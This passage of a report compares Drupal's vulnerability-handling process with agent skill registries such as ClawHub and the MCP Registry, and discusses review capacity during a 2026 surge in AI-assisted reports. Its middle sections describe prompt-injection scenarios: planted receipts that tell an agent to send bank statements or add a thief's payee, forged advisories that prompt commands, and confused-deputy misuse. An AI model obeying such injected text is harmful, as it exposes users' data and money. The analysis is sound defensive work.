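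The registry also checks that the publisher controls the package behind the entry. The author puts the server's registry name in the package, and the registry checks that it matches the entry. For Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, the name goes in a label. Without this step, someone could list somebody else's package under their own valid name.

When the site hosting a Docker image rejected a request because it had received too many, a bug made the registry accept the entry without checking the image's label. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes the flaw and adds that the registry correctly rejected entries for other types of package when the same problem occurred. ClawHub also refuses publication when a scan times out, which is the safer choice for any registry.

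The MCP Registry does not scan server code. According to Model Context Protocol, it leaves that to the package registries and to other catalogues that copy its entries and may add their own checks, ratings or selection. An author who updates an entry must give it a new version number and can't change the old version. But this fixes only the description, and the tools on a remote server can still change, so even a careful check at listing could soon be out of date.

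Users who find a malicious server should first report it to the package registry that holds the code, then open a public issue on the MCP Registry's GitHub project with a title beginning "Abuse report:". The registry's maintainers can then remove the entry from public access. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes the maintainers as "quite permissive". It says they remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, a list that does not include working servers with serious security flaws.

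Publishers could not delete their own entries as of May 2026. The maintainers can remove an entry, but other catalogues may already have copied it. Participants in a 2025 discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, considered keeping malicious entries in the database, clearly marked, so that other catalogues could identify and drop their copies. One participant said the project had no long-term staff for takedowns and suggested finding help from the community or a company. Drupal also depends on volunteers, but they have an agreed procedure and a weekly rota.

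### Catalogues inside companies

Companies can also give their employees a private catalogue of add-ons. Anthropic opened such a marketplace for Claude to businesses on its Team plan in February 2026. In August it began scanning the add-ons for malicious code, but only on the more expensive Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) points out that a company of ten would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. Anthropic tells everyone else to read the code themselves, but small companies are the least likely to have someone who can do that well. Drupal, by comparison, publishes its advisories free for every site owner.

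JFrog, which sells private software registries, offers one for skills. The registry can refuse to install a skill that its scanner has marked suspicious or malicious. JFrog's *Troubleshoot Skills Registry* tells employees who disagree with the result to contact their administrator with the skill's name, version and status, and to explain why they need it. The administrator knows the company's systems and can judge whether the skill is worth the risk, while a moderator of a public registry has to make one decision for users with very different needs.

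### How the public registries compare with Drupal

The table sets Drupal's rules beside those of the two public agent registries in late 2026.

| Registry | Who may publish | Name check | Code check before release | Where to report problems | Copies already installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal.org | Anyone with a confirmed account | None beyond the account | None; one code sample per person for the vetted role | Security team, privately | Site warns its administrators, who update or uninstall |
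| ClawHub | Anyone with an old enough GitHub account | GitHub account; a plugin's scope must match its owner | Automated, for every version | ClawHub for malicious listings; the publisher for flaws | User checks and uninstalls |
| MCP Registry | Anyone who proves control of a name | GitHub, DNS or website, plus ownership of the package | None; left to package registries and other catalogues | Package registry and a public GitHub issue for malicious servers | Maintainers can remove only the listing |

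ClawHub and the MCP Registry both do more than Drupal before publishing an entry. ClawHub looks for malicious content, which Drupal's review of maintainers can't reliably detect, and the MCP Registry makes it harder to impersonate a well-known company. Drupal does more after publication, particularly when an honest author has made a mistake.

### When an honest author leaves a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds that a travel skill on ClawHub passes a city name unchecked into a shell command. Under ClawHub's rules, the researcher should contact the publisher or the source repository rather than use the report button, which is for unsafe or misleading listings. OpenClaw states that ClawHub "does not maintain or patch third-party skill or plugin code". Drupal's security team doesn't usually write fixes either, but it follows each report until the advisory is published.

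The researcher may not find a private way to reach the publisher. The common skill format doesn't require an address for reporting flaws, and ClawHub only advises publishers to link to their source code when possible. Authors who keep their code on GitHub can turn on private reporting there, but each must do so separately. If the researcher posts a public issue instead, attackers can read about the flaw before a fix exists.

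OpenClaw has a private channel for reporting flaws, which uses GitHub's security advisories. OpenClaw's *Security* restricts the channel to flaws in ClawHub itself, such as errors in its website or access controls, and explicitly excludes third-party skills and plugins. OpenClaw publicly discloses flaws in ClawHub software that people install on their own machines, because they need to update it. Users of a vulnerable skill also need to know to update, but ClawHub leaves that announcement to the skill's author.

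An audit finding can partly fill the gap. If one of ClawHub's scanners detects the unchecked city name, the skill's page may show a warning with a recommendation. However, someone who installed the skill last month won't see the warning if they have no reason to revisit the page. Drupal gives each advisory a number that people can cite and normally publishes it with the fix, whereas a public scan finding can point attackers to a flaw that the author hasn't yet fixed.

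If a module's author never responds to a vulnerability report, Drupal can declare the module unsupported and tell sites to uninstall it. ClawHub's nearest equivalent is a moderation hold, which can hide a listing until the owner or a moderator resolves the problem. ClawHub uses holds for severe findings and policy breaches, but it has no rule that places a hold when a vulnerability report goes unanswered for a set time. OpenClaw has moderators, and in February it appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, as its lead security adviser. It would still need to assign someone to follow up on reports about other people's skills.

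## What Drupal's process assumes about authors and code

A skill registry could copy Drupal's procedure for handling reported flaws, but the procedure works only if the author wants the flaw fixed. Almost every step between the private report and the advisory needs the author's help, and the same steps help an author who planted the flaw.

Drupal asks authors to agree in advance to help with security problems. Under *Obtaining Git access*, everyone who publishes code promises to "cooperate with the Drupal Security Team as needed". Under *Opting into security advisory coverage*, maintainers who opt a project in also agree to respond appropriately to reports. Someone who intends harm can make both promises and break them.

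### An accidental flaw

Suppose a skill called expense-filer reads receipts that arrive by email and files expense reports in a company's accounting system. Following SKILL.md, the agent writes each receipt's vendor, date and amount to a file. A script then reads the file and uses a shell command to rename the receipt after the vendor. The author forgot to check the vendor's name, so anyone can email a receipt with a command in the name, and the script will run that command on the employee's computer.

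Suppose also that the registry has adopted Drupal's procedure unchanged. A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately. The duty member confirms it and, following *How a Security Issue goes from Initial Report to Security Advisory*, gives all the skill's maintainers access to the report. The maintainers automatically get an email with instructions.

The author replies the next day and changes the script to rename files directly instead of through a shell, so nothing in a vendor's name can run as a command. The researcher reviews the fix in the private issue while the author looks for similar mistakes elsewhere. The team approves the advisory and publishes it the following Wednesday with the new release.

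Drupal's *General information* describes the team's role as mobilising the maintainer to remove the problem. This makes sense with an honest author, who knows the code better than any team member could. Secrecy also helps, because attackers would learn about the flaw from an early announcement before users could update. It helps less if an attacker has already found the flaw, which the team can't rule out.

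### The same flaw, planted

Now suppose the author left the vendor's name unchecked on purpose and has been emailing receipts with hidden commands to companies that use the skill. The code is the same as before, and the researcher reports it the same way.

This time the registry's email goes to the attacker. They learn that somebody has found the flaw, and they can read the report to see how. They can then copy whatever they still want from the victims' computers, delete evidence and prepare an innocent explanation.

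A malicious author already knows about the flaw, so keeping it secret protects the author and mainly hides it from users, who keep processing receipts. The author could meet Drupal's two-week limit by posting half-finished patches and asking questions.

The author might eventually supply a fix that repairs the vendor field but hides a new weakness in how the script handles dates. Drupal's team and the researcher review the proposed patch, but the team doesn't generally review a module's code, and its published steps don't include comparing the finished release with the patch. The registry could then label the attacker's new release a security update and urge everyone to install it.

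Users of the planted version need to uninstall the skill, change any passwords stored on the computer, and check the accounting system for payments they didn't make. An ordinary advisory to update would leave out these steps.

These failures follow from the procedure itself. A registry that sends every report to the author will warn the attacker whenever the author is the attacker, and attackers have published malicious skills. Measuring how much extra harm the warning causes would require records of what attackers did between the report and the removal, because an attacker who had already taken everything would gain little from two more weeks.

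An attacker can also take over an honest author's account. Drupal's *Supply-chain attack via maintainer account takeover* describes attacks on npm in which criminals collected exposed credentials, added malicious scripts to packages and republished them. If this happened to expense-filer, the registry's email might reach the attacker, but the real author would want to help. Drupal's instructions for unresponsive maintainers mention trying phone and chat as well as email, and a phone call would be a good way to discover a stolen account.

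### Can the security team bypass the maintainer?

A defender of Drupal's model could reply that the security team doesn't have to wait for the maintainer, because it can take over a module under *Contacted by the Security Team. Now what?*. The Drupal Association can also block accounts and remove content that breaks its *Terms of Service*, which forbid users to introduce Trojan horses, logic bombs (code that does damage when some condition is met) and other malicious material.

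However, Drupal's instructions for using these powers mostly deal with neglect. *Marking a project as unsupported for security reasons* applies when a maintainer hasn't responded to several attempts to reach them. *Managing Git access and access to opt into security advisory coverage* allows moderators to revoke code access from someone who has "been warned and advised of a better way to do things". Drupal also lists standard messages for its security team, including one that tells a maintainer the team plans to stop supporting their module, but none of the message titles concerns a malicious author.

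The rules on removing projects have the same gap. Drupal's *Moderating projects and code* gives three grounds for removal: somebody published material without its owner's permission, the licence is incompatible, or, very rarely, the author published an unused project by accident. Otherwise, the project should stay online so that existing sites can still get the code and see that it is unsupported. The page also allows for "extraordinary circumstances, such as valid legal requests" and tells moderators to speak to the security team before removing anything. The team could probably justify removing a planted backdoor, but it would have to rely on its own judgement.

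If the team left the module online as unsupported, the standard warning would mislead users. It cites "a security issue the maintainer didn't fix" and suggests hiring someone to fix it. That is good advice for a neglected module, but users of the planted expense-filer need to know that someone may have stolen from them.

The team also has less opportunity to keep a report from the maintainer since the move to GitLab, because maintainers there see confidential issues immediately, as drumm pointed out. Drupal still accepts reports by email, so a researcher who suspected the author could email the team instead. But nothing in expense-filer's code would give the researcher a reason to suspect anyone.

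So the team has the power to bypass a maintainer, but its written procedures do not give clear instructions for doing so. A registry that copied them would need to add a separate procedure for malicious extensions. OpenSourceMalware's *Community guidelines*, written for a platform where researchers share reports of malicious packages, distinguish these packages from vulnerabilities. Researchers should give maintainers reasonable time to fix a vulnerability where possible, but may disclose an attacker's package at once because "there is no good-faith party to coordinate with".

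The registry would still have to choose a procedure before it knew the author's intent. When in doubt, it could hide the listing and block new downloads before contacting the author. This would stop a malicious author from gaining more victims, though an honest author would lose a few days of new users. ClawHub's moderation holds could serve this purpose. But a hold doesn't protect people who have already installed the skill, and it might prompt an outsider who notices it to search the code for a flaw.

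### Intent and the risk score

Both versions of expense-filer would get the same score on Drupal's 25-point scale. A reasonable vector, based on the values in *Security risk levels defined*, is AC:Basic/A:None/CI:All/II:All/E:Theoretical/TD:All. The attack needs an employee to process a receipt, anyone can send one, and the command can read or change everything the employee can. That gives 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 3 = 20 points, which is Highly Critical.

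In the planted case, the author has been using an exploit from the start, but the team doesn't know that, so it gives the exploit metric 1 point. If somebody discovered the attacks, the metric would rise to 4 and the total to 23. Users would then know that attacks were happening, but not that the author was behind them.

If the team removed the author and declared the skill unsupported, the score would fall to the standard 16 points. A planted flaw could therefore score lower than the same flaw introduced by accident and promptly fixed.

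Adding points for malice wouldn't solve this, because users need different instructions for deliberate and accidental flaws. A separate label would be more useful, and ClawHub already marks some releases as malicious. But the label's accuracy depends on the evidence about the author, and a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake may never be labeled.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Expense-filer's script does the same thing whenever it gets the same input on the same system. The effect of the instructions in SKILL.md is less predictable. Suppose an honest author wrote "Follow any filing notes printed on the receipt" so that the agent would charge a dinner to the right project. A fraudster then sends a receipt with a printed instruction to attach last month's bank statements to the agent's reply. Whether the agent follows it might depend on which model it runs on and, even with the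 same model, on what else is in the conversation.

Li and colleagues saw some of this variation in a pilot study of 18 skills. Their agent, gpt-4o-mini, rewrote ordinary-language values such as city names, and the hidden command ran in none of nine trials. The agent passed on web addresses and dates unchanged, and the attacks worked in those cases. They also tried the larger gpt-4o on five of the skills, and it refused values that were recognisably code. The pilot suggests that the result depends on the model and the wording, but tests on these older models can't show how a current agent would behave.

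This makes it harder to confirm a report. The fraudster's note may fail ten times in the duty member's test and still work for a user with a different model. An advisory would need to name the affected models and host applications as well as the skill's version. Even an unedited skill could become unsafe when its user switched models.

The flaw is also harder to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. A language model processes everything as one sequence of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Renaming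 files without a shell removes the flaw in expense-filer's script, but better wording in SKILL.md would only make the fraudster's note less likely to work, and the registry would have to decide how low a failure rate was acceptable.

The security of a Drupal module also depends on context, since one module can make a flaw in another exploitable. But the security team can install both modules and check whether the flaw is exploitable. For a skill, a security team can only run repeated tests and estimate how often the attack succeeds.

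### Changes without a release

Suppose expense-filer uses a remote tool server to read scanned receipts. If the server's operator later changes it to keep a copy of every receipt, the skill's own files stay the same, so the registry has no new version to examine.

Drupal's advisories list the versions that have a flaw and, if there is a fix, the version site owners should install. For a remote server, the registry would have to give dates instead, for example by warning everyone who used the server between Tuesday and Friday. Those dates might be hard to establish, because the operator could restore the old behaviour before anyone investigated.

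The same arrangement is an advantage when the operator is honest, because fixing the server once protects every user immediately. A fix to a Drupal module protects only the sites that install it.

Software can detect some of these changes. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes MCPShield, which stores fingerprints of tool servers' configurations and checks them for later changes. This could catch a rewritten tool description if the fingerprint covered it, but not the Tuesday-night change, which altered nothing the user could see. Bhardwaj also notes that servers declare the format of each tool's inputs and outputs but not what the tool needs access to. A server that offers file search could therefore also run other commands.

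Some Drupal modules also depend on outside services, such as payment companies, and Drupal issues no advisories for those services either. But a module normally treats a service's reply as data, such as confirmation that a payment succeeded. A tool server's reply enters the model's context, where the model may follow it as an instruction. A registry can't catch a change that an operator makes on the server by checking releases. To find out how often operators make harmful changes, someone would have to test the same servers repeatedly over a long period.

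### Full authority and the confused deputy

Skills and Drupal modules are both weakly isolated. Bhardwaj reports that skills in OpenClaw run with the agent's full system privileges, much as a Drupal module runs with its site's. Drupal developed its procedure for code with this much power, so weak isolation is not in itself a reason to reject the model for skills, although better isolation would benefit both a skill registry and Drupal. The two cases differ in what the code can reach, since a skill may have access to an employee's email and bank records rather than a website.

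They also differ in who decides how the authority is used. Drupal's process excludes flaws that need a powerful permission to exploit. The *Security advisory process and permissions policy* counts even permission to translate the interface as powerful enough. This exclusion assumes that whoever holds the permission decides how to use it, but an agent may hold the permission while acting on text that a stranger wrote.

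Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of an attacker who has less. Norm Hardy described an early example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), and university lecture slides of the same title set out the steps. A compiler, which turns source code into a program, had permission to update the computer's billing file, but ordinary users did not. The compiler also let users name a file for its debugging output. If a user named the billing file, the operating system would confirm that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the bills. The compiler had authority from two sources and, as Hardy put it, "no way to keep them apart".

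An agent that uses expense-filer can make the same mistake. Suppose the company lets the agent add payees to the accounting system, and a fraudulent hotel receipt contains an instruction to add a new bank account. The accounting system checks the agent's permission, finds it valid and adds the thief's account. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sums up this kind of attack: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

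Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an inbox an agent has permission to read may contain hostile instructions. Checking the agent's identity more carefully wouldn't help with this. The researchers argue that a system should check each action when the agent attempts it, considering both what the user delegated and where the text behind the action came from.

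David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's receipt then couldn't add a payee, but it also couldn't file an expense report, since the stranger has no right to do either. Developers would have to divide the work, perhaps by having a restricted model extract the vendor, date and amount and a separate program file the report.

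Drupal's exclusion can leave out dangerous flaws when outsiders have only partial control of an administrator's agent, as is often the case. For example, a company might require a person to approve new payees but let the agent edit report templates freely. If a flaw allowed a template to run code, an outsider could ask the agent for an innocent-looking change to the template and avoid the approval step. Drupal's rule would exclude this flaw if editing templates required an administrator's permission. The exclusion arguably still makes sense where an outsider can make the agent do anything, because they can then take over the system without any flaw in an extension. A registry for agents should consider whether an outsider's text can reach the flaw, whatever permission the agent needs. Experiments are needed to find out how often current agents would carry out requests like the one to change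 the template.

### Who acts on an advisory

Drupal writes its security advisories for people who know they run a website. Drupal says hundreds of thousands of people rely on its security team for these notices. By contrast, an accountant who installed the expense-filer skill in March may have forgotten it by June. If the skill has no version number, the accountant may not be able to tell whether an advisory applies. If a colleague copied the skill's folder to another computer, the registry has no record of that copy.

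An agent could check for advisories itself, and more reliably than most people would. But if it read them as ordinary text, an attacker could forge a notice telling it to run a command to fix the flaw, which would be another prompt injection. It would be safer for the registry to publish a signed list of withdrawn releases, with a fingerprint of each release's files. The host application could then check installed skills against the list without involving the model.

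The host would then have to update the skill or disable it. Disabling is safer when the author may be malicious, because an automatic update would install whatever the author published next. However, a mistaken entry on the list could stop a finance department from filing expenses, so companies would need a way to override it. Drupal leaves this decision to site owners, who know what depends on each module. A registry could learn whether skill users would act in time by inviting them to share usage data and counting how many copies of a withdrawn skill were still running a week after the notice.

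## What Drupal's own records show about review capacity

Twice in the past ten years, Drupal has had more security review work than its volunteers could do. In March 2017 it stopped requiring newcomers to pass a review before they published a full project. In 2026, after AI tools made flaws easy to find, it took outside money for extra help and decided to support each version of its core software for a shorter time. A skill registry that relied on human reviewers would run short of them sooner, because it gets far more submissions.

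The strain began before either date. Dries Buytaert, Drupal's founder, wrote in *Drupal Security Team* that the number of modules the security team supported had doubled in a year, from 2,000 to more than 4,000. The team had barely kept up by recruiting more people and publishing fixes on a regular schedule. He warned that recruitment would not work forever, since no volunteer would spend a few days every week coordinating the team.

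### Dropping the compulsory review in 2017

Under the old rules, a newcomer built a project in a sandbox and then asked volunteers to review it in a public queue. Applications arrived faster than the volunteers could review them. Many worthwhile projects never left the sandbox, and some authors moved theirs to other sites. One developer applied three times and found that reviewers disagreed, with some thinking the module should be part of someone else's module.

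Drupal dropped this requirement on 17 March 2017, except for authors who wanted coverage. It expected authors to create more projects and to leave more of them without coverage, but didn't know whether the increase would be tolerable. About six months later, it compared projects created in the five months before the change with those from the five months after.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| New full projects | Up almost 58% |
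| New projects with a coverage application | Up 344% |
| New projects without coverage on at least 50 sites | Up 150% |
| All projects with stable releases but no coverage | 464 (1.92% of the total) |
| Those of the 464 on more than 50 sites | 130 (0.54% of the total) |

Drupal noticed that 464 was close to the number of extra projects that resulted from the change. If 464 extra projects amount to a 58% increase, authors created about 800 projects in the earlier period and about 1,260, or 250 a month, in the later one. By comparison, ClawHub was adding roughly 850 skills a day in March 2026.

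Much of the 344% rise follows from the new rule. Before the change, newcomers went through the review to publish at all, and Drupal later gave coverage automatically to those of their projects that had stable releases, so few of them had any reason to apply. After the change, every newcomer who wanted coverage had to apply for it. The figure also leaves out applications for projects created outside the two periods, so it doesn't measure growth in the whole queue.

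Drupal had no control group either. It changed the rule for everybody on the same day, while developers were still rewriting modules for Drupal 8, released in late 2015. Some of the 58% might have happened anyway. The comparison measured coverage rather than flaws, so it can't show whether modules became less safe without the review. It does show that after five months of open publishing, few widely used modules lacked coverage. Drupal thought the trend was going in the wrong direction, but too slowly to justify bringing the old rule back.

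Some users misunderstood what they had lost. One site builder, responding to the figures, said professionals would always choose a module that had passed a security review. Another developer pointed out that coverage does not mean a module has been reviewed.

### The quiz and the queue

The 2017 change let authors publish while they waited, but it didn't help volunteers review applications faster. The queue for coverage soon had the same backlog as the queue it replaced. To address this, Drupal proposed an automated quiz on good security practice. Anyone who passed would get the vetted role, and if the quiz worked well, Drupal might also require it before authors could make stable releases.

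The quiz did not replace the reviewers, and nine years later volunteers still review applications by hand. The queue is public, so anyone could measure how waiting times have changed by comparing applications' opening and closing dates. That would be better evidence about review capacity than the 2017 counts.

A quiz would have ended the wait, because a computer can mark any number of answers. But someone who can spot a mistake in a quiz question may still make it in their own code. In 2026, an applicant could also have a language model answer the questions. A skill registry that wanted to test authors without human markers would need a test that a model couldn't pass for them, and authors who write skills with a model's help may think it's fine to use the model for the test too.

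### 256 advisories in five months

The second surge came because vulnerabilities became easier to find. *256 Advisories in Five Months* (Farriss, 2026) reports that Drupal published 256 advisories from June to October 2026, compared with 250 in the previous 30 months. The monthly average rose from about eight to 51. Tiffany Farriss, who helps coordinate the response for the Drupal Association, attributes the surge to AI-assisted discovery.

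| Period in 2026 | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Early 2026, monthly average | 8 |
| June | 28 |
| July and August together | 48 |
| September | 74 |
| October | 106 |
| November | At least 23, plus core fixes |
| 2 December | 45 |

The July and August figure is the 256 minus the figures for the other three months. The rise seems to have come in two steps, a jump in June and a much bigger one in September, with little change over the summer.

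The November figure is a minimum because it covers only the batch of 4 November, described in The DropTimes' *Drupal Issues 23 Security Advisories as Symfony Releases Fixes* (2026). Two weeks later, Drupal also fixed two flaws in its core, including a critical one in the installer, as The DropTimes' *Drupal Fixes Critical Installer Flaw and Gadget Chain* (2026) reports. The 45 advisories of 2 December covered 36 projects, and the team rated 14 of them Critical, according to The DropTimes' *Security Advisories Across 36 Contributed Projects* (2026). Drupal published more advisories that day than in five average months at the start of the year.

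An advisory normally marks the repair of an existing flaw, sometimes an old one, so these numbers don't mean that Drupal's code suddenly got worse. Jacob Rockowitz, who maintains Webform, a popular module for building forms, fixed more than 20 security issues with help from Codex. In *Vibing Drupal*, he writes that some of them had lingered for years. He had done most of the work on the module a decade earlier, when he had more time, and some of the flaws were hard even to reproduce. Codex occasionally wrote sloppy code, but it helped him understand the causes. The fixes made Webform's users safer, even though they appear in advisory counts as a sharp rise.

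Sites get that benefit only if they install the fixes, and flaws that are easy to find help attackers too. Anthropic's scanner found the installer flaw that Drupal fixed in November. *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 25 November attackers were exploiting it and the US government's cybersecurity agency had given federal agencies three days to patch it.

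To find out how much of the surge comes from old mistakes, somebody could check when each flaw entered the code. This would be tedious, but Drupal keeps the full history of its modules' code. If most flaws date from before 2025, better searching is the likely explanation. If many are recent, developers may be introducing flaws faster, perhaps by publishing AI-written code they haven't checked.

The number of advisories also differs from the number of unsafe modules. On 9 September, 11 of the 20 advisories concerned a single module for logging in through another service, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Team Publishes 20 Contributed-Project Advisories, 11 for SAML SSO* (2026). The October 2024 rule that lets the team handle some minor module flaws in public came during the 30-month baseline. Some flaws that would have received an advisory in early 2024 may not have received one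 in 2026, so the true rise could be somewhat larger than the published one.

Other open-source projects saw similar surges. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* reports that the monthly number of new CVE identifiers for Erlang and Elixir, two related programming languages, rose from one in January to 80 in August. A cause specific to Drupal is therefore unlikely. However, Alpha-Omega was also paying for security work in those languages, so they can't serve as a control group for its grant to Drupal.

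### Arrivals minus completions

A team's backlog at the end of a month is the backlog it started with, plus the reports that arrived, minus the reports it finished:

backlog at end = backlog at start + arrivals − completions

Suppose a team starts with nothing waiting, gets 40 valid reports a month and finishes 30. After a year it has 120 reports waiting, and a new one joins a four-month queue. If arrivals then fall to 30 a month, the team can keep pace again, but the backlog stays at 120. To clear it within another year, the team would have to finish 40 reports a month.

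The number of advisories Drupal publishes shows how many reports its team finished, but not whether the backlog grew or shrank. Drupal published 106 advisories in October. If 80 reports that needed an advisory had arrived that month, the backlog would have shrunk by 26, but if 150 had arrived, it would have grown by 44. A registry that wanted to know whether it was keeping up would therefore have to track the number of open reports and their age. It could publish both without revealing any vulnerability.

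Some completed work also needs further fixes. Drupal's list of advisories from autumn 2026, which opens with *htmLawed* (2026), includes a second advisory for Media Alias Display, a module that shows files at readable web addresses, because an earlier fix had not fully solved the problem. Rushing reviews can therefore increase the number of cases completed one month and the number arriving the next. Invalid reports also add to the load, because someone has to read them before the team can reject them.

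### How the grant divides the work

The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Secures Alpha-Omega Grant for AI-Era Security Work* (2026) reports that the grant was announced on 19 May. It comes from a programme that places security engineers in open-source projects, 26 of them across 11 software communities. Alpha-Omega started the programme in May with six-month engagements and has since renewed it for another six months.

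In *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*, Farriss explains why Drupal paid several people for part of their time instead of hiring one full-time engineer. Engineers can't approve their own fixes, so a single engineer would probably have produced findings faster than volunteers could review them. The Drupal Association had learned from an earlier funding scheme, for Drupal 8, that paying for only one stage of the work doesn't speed up the whole.

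Drew Webber scans the code of Drupal core and modules for flaws and writes patches. Greg Knaddison and Michael Hess, both already on the security team, review patches and sort incoming reports, and the grant pays for some of the work they would otherwise do unpaid. Neil Drumm, who proposed the move to GitLab, looks after Drupal.org, including the systems that build and distribute packages. An attacker who got into those systems could reach many sites at once, so Drupal treats looking after them as a separate job.

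An example with invented numbers illustrates the case for this division. If an engineer writes eight fixes a week and volunteers have time to review five, the backlog grows by three a week and reaches 78 after six months. A second engineer would add eight more fixes a week to the backlog without getting any more to users. Funding enough reviewers to check all eight of the first engineer's fixes would get three more to users each week.

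The funded team's first six weeks followed a similar pattern. It resolved ten security issues, two more than the minimum it had promised for the full six months, but it also filed more than 30 new ones, about three for each one it resolved. Some of the new issues may have been minor or easy to fix. The Association concluded that review capacity, and not only discovery, was becoming the constraint, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative*.

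Farriss had expected finding and fixing flaws to be most of the job, but adapting Drupal's process to the volume of AI-assisted reports turned out to be harder. The reports were better than expected, but good reports don't necessarily reduce the work. A reviewer can reject a vague or mistaken report in a few minutes, while a convincing one requires several people to reproduce the flaw, fix it and check the fix.

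Better tools can reduce the time each report takes. The team has used AI models to sort about 40,000 old emails from the security mailbox and flag duplicates, running the models on its own machines to keep sensitive details private. It also wants software to check whether each new report has enough detail to reproduce the flaw before a person reads the report. This would help most with poor reports, because someone must still decide whether the patch for a good one works and breaks nothing else.

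In October, Farriss credited the grant with keeping the volunteer process moving. That is plausible, since the reviewers were doing work Drupal needed, but Drupal's records don't show how much was due to the grant and how much to other changes. The July move to GitLab also made module fixes easier to test, and maintainers such as Rockowitz were using AI to write fixes as well as receiving reports from people who used AI. No comparable part of Drupal went without the grant, so nobody knows how many of the 256 advisories the volunteers would have handled without it.

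The team itself has added few new people. Four provisional members became full members in October, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Team Adds Rudloff, Zhao, Driesen and Kalata as Full Members* (2026), but they already had experience reporting and fixing flaws and coordinating advisories. Promotion gives them more authority but no more time. The grant is also temporary, and Farriss argues that Drupal needs lasting funding for security work and release management.

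### Modules that nobody fixed

A report also needs a maintainer with time to act on it. Between 10 June and 19 August 2026, the security team declared 16 projects unsupported, according to The Drop Times' count from Drupal's archive. Three were in June, ten in July and three in August. Drupal published 76 advisories of all kinds from June to August, so in about a fifth of them the team told site owners to uninstall a project because no fix was available.

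The true number is probably at least 17. The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Advisories Cover Geolocation Field, WissKI, Paragraphs, and AI Modules* (2026) lists another unsupported project, Tealium iQ Tag Management, in the batch of 24 June, and the count of 16 includes nothing from that date. Drupal may have changed the entry before the count. When the team restores a project, it rewrites the advisory, as it did for the GroupEx PRO module. The team declared the module unsupported on 28 October, somebody released a fix, and a week later the *htmLawed* list showed an ordinary advisory with a note about the project's earlier status. A count from the archive can therefore miss modules that were temporarily unsupported.

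GroupEx PRO is also a sign that the threat of removal can work. A known flaw was still unfixed when the team told sites to uninstall the module, and a fix appeared within seven days. The announcement may have prompted the fix, but the work might already have been under way.

Few sites seem to have used the modules in the August group, which included Screenshot. One site reported using Gammu SMS Daemon, and eight reported Link content parser. The advisories don't include a reason for so many removals so close together. Automated scanning is a likely cause, because it can check thousands of neglected modules with little effort, including those with so few users that a person would have little reason to check them by hand. Each confirmed flaw then goes to a maintainer who may have stopped reading messages years ago.

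In the autumn, removals made up a smaller share of most batches. One of the 20 advisories on 9 September led to a removal, as did none of the 23 on 4 November and one of the 45 on 2 December. On 28 October, however, the team declared at least three projects unsupported. The lower share in most batches could mean that most maintainers were answering, or that the team was still waiting for replies about flaws people had reported in the rush since September.

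ClawHub's catalogue probably contains many skills that their authors no longer maintain, since publishing one takes little effort. If ClawHub adopted Drupal's rule for unsupported projects, a thorough scan for flaws could lead to hundreds of removals in a few weeks. Announcing each removal would be simple, but staff would first have to confirm the flaw, try to reach the author and wait for a reply.

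### Shorter support for Drupal core

The surge has also led Drupal to shorten security support for minor versions of its core, such as 11.3. Since 2018 each minor version has received 12 months of support, but from 2027 this will fall to eight. *Security support for Drupal core minor versions reduced to 8 months* (2026), Drupal's notice of the change, attributes it to a "tsunami" of AI-assisted reports, which has created more work than the security team can sustain at its current level of funding. If fixes take longer, attackers with language models have more time to find the same flaws.

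A minor version of Drupal will get six months of ordinary bug fixes and then two months of security fixes only. Site owners used to have about six months to move to a new minor version after its release, and will now have about two (Abbas, 2026, *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain*). The last minor version in each major series keeps its 12 months of support, and Drupal will still support each major series for at least four years.

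Drupal expects the change to cut backporting, the work of adapting a core security fix to older supported versions, by 30%. The release schedule implies a similar figure. Drupal publishes a minor version about every six months, so 12 months of support keeps two versions in each series supported at a time. Eight months would keep an average of about 1.3 (8 ÷ 6), a third fewer. The exception for the last version in a series would make the reduction slightly smaller.

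Preparing releases had also become a bottleneck. Jason (2026), in *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall*, reports that the core security release of November 2025 needed 39 separate sets of code changes and wasn't available until after 23:00 UTC, later than planned. Release managers estimated that six advisories across seven supported branches could need up to 86 sets, which is about two per advisory on each branch.

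Much of this extra work comes from a policy Drupal adopted in 2011. The managers build each security release from the previous release instead of from the latest code, so that site owners get the fix with as few unrelated changes as possible. They must then reconcile the fix with whatever developers have changed since. The managers want to change how they prepare releases. Building from the latest code would save them time, but a site owner installing an urgent fix would also get changes that nobody had tested on that site.

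Reducing support lowers the number of arrivals in the backlog equation, or at least the work each one brings, without new funding, but site owners have to upgrade more often. More than two fifths of the Drupal sites that reported in August 2026 were already running versions the project had stopped maintaining, so some owners will probably miss the shorter deadline too. A skill registry could similarly support only the newest version of each skill. Users who had tested an older version with their own agents would then have to switch quickly or go without fixes.

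### Reviewing 500 skills a day

Suppose a registry required a person to read every submission, which Drupal has never done. Suppose also that authors submit 500 skills a day and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each. Both numbers are illustrative, not measured.

500 × 15 minutes = 7,500 minutes = 125 hours a day

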